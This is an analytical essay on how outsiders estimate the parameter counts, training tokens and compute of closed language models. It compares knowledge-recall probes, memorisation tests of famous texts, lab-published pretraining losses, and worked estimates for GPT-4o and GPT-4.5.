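The two commenters disagreed mainly about which chips and number format OpenAI had in mind, and that was enough to make their estimates differ two- to sevenfold. Judging from the quality of Chinese models, the commenter with the lower estimate also didn't expect a model as good as GPT-5 to need more than 900 billion parameters. That inference depends on how long OpenAI trained GPT-5 and how good its methods were, the unknowns that a serving estimate was supposed to avoid.

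### Knowledge probes

A model has to store a fact like a particular college's founding year, because it can't work it out from general principles, and storage takes parameters. Li cites one estimate that a parameter can hold about 2 bits of knowledge, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and another of about 3.6 bits, from Morris and colleagues. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could store about 220 million founding years if they stored nothing else.

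This limit is much too loose to estimate a model's size. If each answer in Li's test took 9 bits, about 6,000 parameters could hold them all. The size estimates come from a regression instead, and the storage argument only explains why one might expect the regression to work.

Li's test, called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Many of the harder questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them, so that a lucky guess at the field doesn't earn full marks. Li sorted the questions using six models, ordered from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes in the tier of the first model that can answer it, and questions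 that none can answer go in the seventh.

After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li gave each model the average of its scores in the seven tiers and fitted a line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = α log₁₀ N + β

The slope α is 0.159, so accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.91. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

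In these formulas N is the total parameter count. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters only 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, since the routing step can send a question to whichever expert holds the answer. But these percentages may exaggerate the difference. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for a good correlation. In the first version of Li's paper, the typical error was 1.69-fold with active parameters and 1.49-fold with total parameters.

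Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion. The order matches Willison's informal test, in which GPT-5.5 listed the most of his projects and Opus 4.8 the fewest. The largest estimates are extrapolations, because no model in the fit has more than 1.6 trillion parameters, and only a few open models have a trillion or more.

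### Refusals, reasoning and scoring

The estimates for Opus are hard to believe. Without reasoning, Li's estimates go from 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, which score zero like wrong answers, rather than to smaller models. Refusals also rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, from 15% to 85% on one of the harder tiers. Overall accuracy fell by 21.5 points, which would translate into a 22-fold drop in estimated size under the formula. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

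Reasoning can move an estimate just as far in the other direction. It added only 2.3 points on average, but it added 14.6 for Claude Opus 4.1, raising the estimate from about 100 billion parameters to 847 billion. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose size is public, it added 17.3 points, equivalent to a 12-fold increase in estimated size. Turning reasoning on doesn't add parameters, so these gains must come from better retrieval or from attempting more questions.

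The estimates also depend heavily on the scoring method. In the first version, Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found that Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more. After dropping that step and removing 131 doubtful questions, Sturb and LawrenceC put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

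In response, Li posted estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, using other choices of penalty, floor and calibration models. Li wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The current version drops the penalty, which removes the two most arbitrary choices. The estimate is still sensitive to the choice of questions and models, since the same no-penalty rule had given 7.6 trillion on the earlier ones.

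Several marking schemes fit the open models about equally well but give different estimates for the closed ones, so a good fit to open models can't establish which scheme is right. The 3.2-fold band covers only the scatter around one line and leaves out the uncertainty about which line to use. One outside figure supports the current version. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reports that Elon Musk put Grok 4.20 at 500 billion parameters, and Li's estimate is 689 billion.

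Li's questions can also help indicate whether two models share parameters, a use that depends less on scoring. Unrelated models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while models that share parameters often do. When both were wrong, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same answer 56% of the time, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.1 may therefore come from a new pretraining run, in which case outsiders shouldn't assume it has GPT-5's size or compute. The counts are small, between 7 and 71 shared errors per pair.

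### The Densing Law

Ordinary benchmarks would make poor tests of model size, because small models keep getting better at them. The Densing Law defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. It finds that the highest density doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, someone who estimated a new model's size by comparing its scores with those of year-old models would overestimate it about 11-fold.

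Sturb and LawrenceC ask in a footnote whether the law might only reflect labs spending ever more compute on small models. The refitted Chinchilla law suggests that this explains a limited part of the trend. A model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter matches a compute-optimal model 4.2 times its size, which is about two doublings, or seven months of the trend. No amount of training lets a model match a compute-optimal one more than about seven times its size, so overtraining alone could explain no more than ten months. Better data, distillation and post-training have to account for the rest.

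Li tested whether the law also holds for rare facts by adding release date to the regression for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If models learned such facts as quickly as the law says they gain other abilities, accuracy at a given size would rise by 1.29 points a month. It rose by 0.13 points (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), while GPQA Diamond scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

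This result has held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without the reasoning versions, and with and without the floor on scores. The trend stayed close to zero every time. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of facts, so Li's test limits where the law applies but doesn't refute it.

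### Next words from famous books

Nikolić avoids questions, refusals and marking schemes by asking models to continue well-known texts. The test uses 37 of them, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each prompt gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words or tokens and asks for the next word. Nikolić samples 100 positions for each text and length, tries five wordings of the request at each position, and counts the position as correct if any wording produces the right word. Four obscure recent texts supply a baseline for how well the model guesses when it hasn't memorised the passage.

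Each model ends up with 444 numbers: its accuracy for every text and length, both as measured and with the baseline subtracted. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these numbers on which the models differ most. Nikolić calls a model's value on this sum z and fits it to the sizes of 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

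The fit has an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. Nikolić halves the estimate for a closed model to get a lower bound, then gets a second lower bound by comparing the closed model with each dense model, text by text. If the closed model does better by more than chance would explain, Nikolić infers that it is larger, and the size of the largest dense model it beats becomes the second bound. The final lower bound is the higher of the two.

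Nikolić checked the bounds on 16 open mixtures of experts, and none exceeded the model's true total. The bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of that total, and most were far below it. The bound came closest to the true size for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters. The formula estimated 302 billion, and the bound stayed below the true size only because the estimate was halved.

For closed models the bounds are mostly much lower than Li's estimates. The GPT-4o and Haiku figures below are conversions of Li's accuracy scores with the fitted line:

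| Model | Li, estimate | Li, 90% band | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 680 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 330 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 9 to 90 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 770 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
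| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 500 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |

The two methods can both be right about nearly every model here, since a lower bound doesn't contradict a higher estimate. The exception is Haiku 4.5, whose lower bound is above Li's estimate, though still within the band around it. Li's test suggests that Haiku 4.5 is smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's suggests that it is larger. Nikolić attributes the fall in Li's estimate to the penalty for wrong answers, but the estimate also falls in the version without a penalty, so refusals are a better explanation.

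The three OpenAI models have the same bound because each beat Cohere's Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, and none beat the next largest reference model, which has 124 billion. Every bound from this method must equal the size of a reference model, so models of very different sizes can share a bound, and no bound can exceed 405 billion. The identical bounds are therefore too weak a basis for Nikolić's inference that OpenAI has stopped adding parameters.

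### Does longer training make a model look larger?

The more often a fact appears during training, the more likely a model is to recall it, until the model's capacity fills up. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model of about a trillion parameters would need 100 passes over Wikidata to store every fact in it. Two models of the same size can therefore recall different amounts because one was trained on the facts more times. Size estimates based on recall will tend to be too high for heavily trained models and too low for undertrained ones.

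If training on ten times as many tokens raised a model's accuracy on Li's test by just 5 points, the estimate of its size would double.

Neither method corrects for how long a model was trained. Li's line uses only parameter count, and Li lists the assumption of roughly similar training across models as a limitation. The tests in the main text allow for release date, reasoning and architecture, but not for training tokens. Nikolić's formula has no term for training tokens either, and depends on the explicit assumption that size affects accuracy more than anything else, including training duration. Nikolić concedes that if duration varied widely between models and size didn't, the principal component would track duration instead.

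The close fit to 19 dense models doesn't prove the assumption, because the amount of text they were trained on didn't vary much. Developers trained the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models in the set on 12 to 18 trillion tokens, while model size varies 50-fold across the whole set. How often *Alice in Wonderland* appears in a model's training depends on the total amount of training text, not on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The book therefore appeared about as often in the training of the smallest Llama 3.1 as in that of the largest, even though the smallest was far more overtrained. An outsider could misjudge the size of a closed model trained on much more text than these.

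Nikolić also tests a separate assumption, that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's data. If they are, the texts' order of difficulty should be similar across models. It is, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But this test can't detect longer training, because a model trained on all 37 texts ten times as often as another could still produce the same order.

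Some results for open models suggest that the effect of overtraining is modest. Developers used far more training text in 2025 than in 2023, so if the extra text mattered a great deal, accuracy at a given size should have climbed substantially on Li's test. Over the whole period, the slight upward trend would make a new model look about 1.9 times as large as an old one of the same size, though the top of the confidence interval is about five times. Other changes may have hidden part of the effect, since newer models refuse more often and learn from more synthetic text, which may contain fewer obscure facts.

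The largest errors in Li's calibration don't track the number of training tokens either. The line overestimates Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B by a factor of 3.5 to 4.2, but it puts several small Qwen models at only 30% to 40% of their true size, even though Alibaba trains its models on more text than Meta used for Llama 3. It estimates Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, at 18 billion parameters, an error Li suspects is due to refusals.

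Nikolić's results include a cleaner comparison, between Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which have the same number of active parameters. Maverick has 3.7 times as many parameters in total, but Meta trained it on fewer tokens (22 trillion). The formula's estimate for Maverick is 3.2 times its estimate for Scout, so the estimates follow total size closely despite Scout's longer training. This is only one pair of models, and their token counts differ by less than a factor of two.

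The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o suggest the opposite. Li's scores convert to about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4 and 390 billion for GPT-4o, a ratio of 1.6. Erdil's figures are 1.8 trillion and 200 billion, a ratio of 9. If Erdil is right, Li's method makes GPT-4 look about a third of its true size and GPT-4o about twice its true size. Longer training of GPT-4o would produce this pattern, and so would distillation from a larger model. The pattern could also be due to chance, because both errors are within Li's uncertainty band.

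Overtraining may distort size estimates more for large flagships than for small models. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can store about 2 gigabytes of knowledge. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it may well have reached that limit before training ended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can store about 400 gigabytes and was trained on only 33 trillion tokens. With 200 times the capacity and about twice the text, it is much more likely to have had room left, in which case more training would have made it look larger. If a closed lab trained a similar model on 150 trillion tokens, the figure that Patel's unnamed source gave for one frontier model, both methods might overestimate its size. A simple experiment could measure this effect by running both tests on saved versions of one open model from different stages of pretraining, since its size is fixed and only the number of tokens changes.

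Even an unbiased estimate of total parameters would not show how many are active. Among the open mixture-of-experts models released since late 2024, the active share ranges from about one in six for Llama 4 Scout to one in 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If GPT-5.5 does have 4.7 trillion parameters, a share in that range would mean about 140 to 730 billion active parameters.

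## Pretraining losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Placing a model of known size on an equal-loss curve also requires its loss, which closed labs rarely publish. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with a curve for the Claude models. Both posts were about how to pace AI development. Pachocki proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for them. The posts gave outsiders the loss, which is the quantity scaling laws predict, for models whose size and compute they can only guess.

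### The two series

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same set of code, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training. The Chinese news outlet 机器之心 lists many of the loss values from both labs, together with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
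| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

In natural-log units, GPT-4o's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct next token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to 47%. Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward.

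| Anthropic model | Date | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
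| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, although 机器之心 gives September in one place.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Comparing the losses directly would imply that Claude 1 predicts text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is absurd. Even the shapes need careful interpretation. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. These similar declines may not mean equal progress, because some of each loss is irreducible, and the irreducible share may be quite different for the two test sets.

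### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GPT-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, although Erdil estimates from serving speed and price that GPT-4o is about a ninth of GPT-4's reported size. If so, the two models lie on about the same equal-loss curve. Anyone who inferred their sizes from these losses, using the same formula and ratio of tokens to parameters for both, would conclude that the models were about equally large.

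If Erdil is roughly right, however, extra training tokens can't account for the whole ninefold difference in size, because the refitted Chinchilla law sets a limit of 6.8-fold. Even if Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is half the true size, so that GPT-4o is 4.5 times smaller than GPT-4, it would have needed 33 times as many tokens as GPT-4, assuming GPT-4 was compute-optimal. With one in eight parameters active in both models, that is about 150 trillion tokens, ten times what Meta used for Llama 3 in the same year.

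Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, with the same active share, implies about 70 tokens per active parameter. That is above the Chinchilla ratio, so GPT-4 doesn't appear to have been undertrained, and matching it probably required OpenAI to change something besides the number of tokens. Better data, a better architecture or distillation from a larger model would improve performance per parameter. The loss can't be used to tell which of these OpenAI used, and it doesn't account for any compute spent on a teacher model.

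More code in the training data would also lower the loss, because OpenAI tested the models on code. A model could improve on this test without getting better at predicting other text, and an outsider would mistake the change in data for a larger or longer training run.

The two losses may also not be equal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fitted 5% more code into each token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.861 per GPT-4-sized token. GPT-4o would then be the better predictor, by more than the published gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

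Other choices can shift a measured loss with little effect on the finished product. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a lab lowers the learning rate at the end of training, additional training objectives, and test data in a format the model isn't used to. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

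### What the flat years could mean

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That may be right about capability, but pretraining could still have improved while the loss stayed flat. A lab that used every improvement to make its models smaller at the same quality would also have a flat loss, and its customers would see lower prices and faster answers, as OpenAI's customers did with GPT-4o.

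gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less flattering explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat. It accounts well for the sudden change of slope, and OpenAI could have been shrinking its models during the same two years.

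These accounts differ in what they imply about training compute. Under the first, compute could have risen while loss stayed flat, because overtraining takes extra compute. Under gw's, there may have been little successful growth in compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That plot would help a lot to settle the question, though it wouldn't separate the effects of overtraining from those of changes in data and architecture.

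### Why the Chinchilla law gives no answer

The refitted Chinchilla law cannot give a minimum compute for GPT-4o, because the law's irreducible loss E is about 1.82 and GPT-4o's loss is 0.904. The same is true of every OpenAI model in the series, since all their losses are below 1.

OpenAI's models can reach a loss below E because E is specific to a particular text and tokenizer, and code is usually more predictable than the general text that Hoffmann and colleagues used. A held-out loss is an average over many kinds of text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that test sets usually combine these kinds, and they introduce a benchmark that measures models on 546 separate domains. Changing the mixture of text changes the average loss, and therefore the fitted coefficients.

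Keeping the refitted exponents and guessing a new E doesn't help much. The internal model's loss shows that E for OpenAI's code must be below 0.732 but says little else about it. The implied improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra depends enormously on the guess:

| Assumed irreducible loss | GPT-4o's loss above it | GPT-6.2 Astra's loss above it | Implied gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
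| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 4.6× |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12× |
| 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 35× |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | about 870× |

Effective compute here combines real FLOP with gains from better training methods, so even with a correct E, the two would still have to be separated. The exponents may also differ for code.

To make the losses usable, OpenAI would have to publish parameters, tokens or compute for at least a few of the models. Flagship models alone would be hard to fit, because the training recipe changed from one to the next and each change adds unknowns. A few small runs with one recipe, with their losses measured on the same code, would be more informative. Gadre and colleagues needed only five such runs, one of them overtrained, to predict the loss of a much larger model.

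With a scaling law fitted to the right training recipe, a flagship model's loss and training compute would nearly determine its size. For example, if the compute were 4.5 times the minimum for that loss, exponents like the refitted ones would leave two possible sizes, a quarter of the optimal size or about 18 times it. Serving speed and price would easily rule out the larger one. The method works less well near the optimum, where the compute needed to reach a given loss changes little with model size.

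### A ceiling on compute

Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to supplying the missing number. McCandlish gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this includes post-training, so pretraining alone took even less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the low compute to rapid algorithmic progress and considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss.

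In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov used the ceiling to lower an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models. The guess fell from about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep serving costs consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to assume less efficient servers and a different number format in training.

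The ceiling can't be used to check whether Nesov divided the correction properly, because the model size it allows depends on the ratio. At 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 60 allows up to 530 billion active parameters, while a ratio of 400, which is more typical of recent open flagships, allows about 200 billion. McCandlish's statement also covered only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have exceeded the limit.

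Nesov thinks the loss curves suggest that both labs continue pretraining existing models between releases. An early version might then be close to compute-optimal and later ones overtrained. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, is Fable 5 (0.250) after more training. If so, an estimate of Fable 5's size would also apply to Fable 5.2, but an estimate of Fable 5's training compute would be too low for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 could also be a new model with a better recipe, which could have produced the same drop in loss.

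### From capability back to loss

Most closed models have no published loss, so outsiders would like to infer it from capability. The labs' own figures show that this inference can be badly wrong. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have base losses within 0.002 of each other, but their AECI scores range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so ranking their base models by score would put them in the wrong order.

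According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. So a weak score is evidence against a very low loss, but a strong score may come from a better base model or from more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which supports the common belief that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. This doesn't prove it, because different models can have nearly equal losses, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o do.

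Ivanov measured the effect in open models on 30 November 2026. The sample was every open reasoning model with a known base model and a public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was too large for the available machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

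score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The fit has an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace would have continued even if the base models had not improved.

The study also bears on Toby Ord's objection to OpenAI's chart. Ord argued that a loss measured on code is confounded because developers have put more emphasis on code in training their recent models, which would exaggerate the recent fall in loss. Ivanov repeated the study's analysis with web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the main result hardly changed. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

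This is reassuring about the choice of test text in Ivanov's regression, but it only partly answers Ord. All 19 models date from 2025 or 2026, while OpenAI's series starts in 2022. The largest shift towards code may have happened before Ivanov's sample begins. The models also differ in size by a factor of more than 100. Over such a wide range, losses on any two kinds of text will correlate strongly, even if a change in the training mixture moves one of them by a few percent.

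Ivanov's main result implies that an outsider's conversion from score to loss goes out of date quickly. Someone who calibrated it on last year's models and applied it to a new model that scored 13.3 points higher would attribute the whole rise to lower loss. Only about 6.4 points would actually come from lower loss, so they would overstate the fall in loss by a factor of 2.1 (1.6 to 3.1 across Ivanov's interval).

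Converting loss to compute enlarges the error. With the refitted law's exponents, an improvement that took three times the effective compute would look like one that took about 13 times. A year-old calibration would therefore overestimate compute by a factor of about 4.4. That more than offsets the shortfall from training at 200 tokens per parameter and nearly offsets the shortfall at 2,000.

Adding the release date to the calibration removes the average drift, but doesn't account for differences in how heavily labs rely on reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the rate applies to closed models. Anthropic's scores rose faster for a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss eight months later. The two rates are on different scales, though. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks,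 with too little overlap to compare its scores directly with the public ones.

The relation between loss and capability may have shifted again in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but its capability scores did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If they are right, an outsider would also need to know how much text a model generated during a test before inferring anything about its base model from the score.

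## Estimating one closed model from all the evidence

No single kind of evidence gives a closed model's size, training tokens and compute together, so an outsider who wants figures for one particular model has to combine several. The usual shortcut fills the gap with the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. It is safer to leave the ratio unknown and work it out from the other estimates, errors included:

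1. Choose a range for the active parameters, N. Serving data and memory tests mostly give the total, so multiply that by a range for the active share.
2. Choose a range for pretraining compute, C, and note where each figure came from. If a figure includes post-training, subtract that part.
3. Calculate the training tokens, D = C/(6N), and the ratio, r = D/N = C/(6N²).
4. Compare D with the text a lab could have had, and r with the ratios in open model families. Drop the combinations that fail.
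5. If C came from test scores, correct it for the ratio found in step 3 and repeat.

Since N is squared in the formula for r, an error in size counts double. If C is uncertain by a factor f_C, N by a factor f_N, and the two errors are independent, the factor for the ratio is given by

ln f_r = √[(ln f_C)² + (2 ln f_N)²]

If the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5, the size estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, then the ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain by a factor of 8.4 in either direction and the token count by 5.8. It is often doubtful that the errors are independent. For example, if a small model is unusually good, its high scores would inflate a compute estimate based on scores, and the higher price the lab can charge would inflate a size estimate based on price.

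### GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a good historical case because outsiders have published both a compute figure and a size for it. These are the sourced inputs:

| Input | Value | Error, either way | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5× | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores |
| Total parameters | 200 billion | 2× | Erdil, from speed and price |
| Total parameters, alternative | 390 billion | 3.2× | Li, converted from recall of facts |
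| Active share | one in eight, or all | unknown | a blog commenter's figure for GPT-4, or a dense model |

The factor of 5 is the upper end of the errors in Epoch AI's cross-validation, and that range may be too narrow. Epoch AI labels the GPT-4o figure "low-precision", the middle of three grades, and the middle grade in its database notes covers errors of up to a factor of 10.

Everything in the next table except Erdil's and Li's sizes is calculated from those inputs:

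| Reading | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, N = √(C/120) | 563 billion | 11 trillion | 20 |
| Erdil's size, dense | 200 billion | 32 trillion | 160 |
| Erdil's size, one in eight active | 25 billion | 253 trillion | 10,000 |
| Li's size, dense | 390 billion | 16 trillion | 42 |
| Li's size, one in eight active | 49 billion | 130 trillion | 2,700 |

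The compute-optimal estimate of GPT-4o's size is 2.8 times Erdil's figure of 200 billion parameters, even if every parameter is active. For the Chinchilla rule to give 200 billion, the true training compute would have to be 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate. But GPT-4o could still be nearly compute-optimal. If the model is dense and twice as large as Erdil's figure, it has 400 billion parameters, and compute-optimal training would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate, well within the error.

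Changing one input at a time, starting from Erdil's size and a dense model, gives:

| Change | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 trillion | 160 |
| Compute five times lower | 6.3 trillion | 32 |
| Compute five times higher | 158 trillion | 790 |
| Size halved | 63 trillion | 630 |
| Size doubled | 16 trillion | 40 |

Combining the two errors with the formula above gives a ratio between 19 and 1,300. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it treats a factor of two as a 90% limit on the error in size, while Erdil wrote only that the size could "easily" be off by that much.

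The active share matters more than either error, and the check in step 4 helps here. With 25 billion active parameters, OpenAI would have needed 253 trillion tokens. That is about 17 passes over a dataset the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3 in the same year, which had 15 trillion tokens, and repetition on that scale hurt the models in ByteDance's experiments. Even without repetition, OpenAI would have needed most of the 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text that Epoch AI thinks exist, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. We can therefore rule out the combination of 25 billion active parameters and Epoch AI's compute figure. If the compute were five times lower, the same 25 billion parameters would need 51 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per active parameter, which is conceivable. So GPT-4o can be very sparse only if Epoch AI's compute figure is much too high. Erdil suspects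 that OpenAI distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, which would raise its scores and inflate that figure.

One can also estimate size from the ratio of training tokens to active parameters, which is plausibly about 50 to 1,000 for flagships. N = √(C/(6r)) then gives a range from 80 billion active parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens to 360 billion trained on 18 trillion. Allowing for the error in compute widens the size range to 36 to 800 billion. The narrower range fits Erdil's total for GPT-4o if at least 40% of the model's parameters are active, and it fits Li's total with as few as one in five active.

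### The compute figure already contains a ratio

The compute-optimal method estimates GPT-4o's training compute from its test scores, then its size from that compute. Comparing the results with GPT-4o's capability would not test them, because they are already based on that capability.

The imputed figure also matches, to two digits, the known compute of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the calibration set. Meta trained that model on 39 tokens per parameter. If OpenAI trained a dense 200-billion-parameter model on 160 tokens per parameter, it needed more compute to reach the same quality, and the imputed figure is too low. A higher compute figure implies more tokens per parameter, which requires a further correction. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, and assuming equally good training recipes, repeating the correction until the figures stop changing gives 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 55 trillion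 tokens and 275 tokens per parameter.

If OpenAI's recipe was twice as efficient as Meta's, the same calculation gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 trillion tokens and 94 tokens per parameter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the recipes compared, so these corrections don't improve the central estimate. They show that GPT-4o's ratio of tokens to parameters could differ threefold for reasons that can't be determined from benchmark scores.

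### Later OpenAI models

A newer estimate for GPT-4.5 does not use benchmarks. Epoch AI drew on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak. Multiplying the low figures together gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ones 7 × 10^26, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10^26.

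Epoch AI's older list of large models gives GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an imputed value. This is below the low end of the hardware calculation and about a quarter of its middle value. Under the Chinchilla rule, the imputed value implies 730 billion parameters and the middle hardware value implies 1.5 trillion, so using the hardware value doubles the estimated size.

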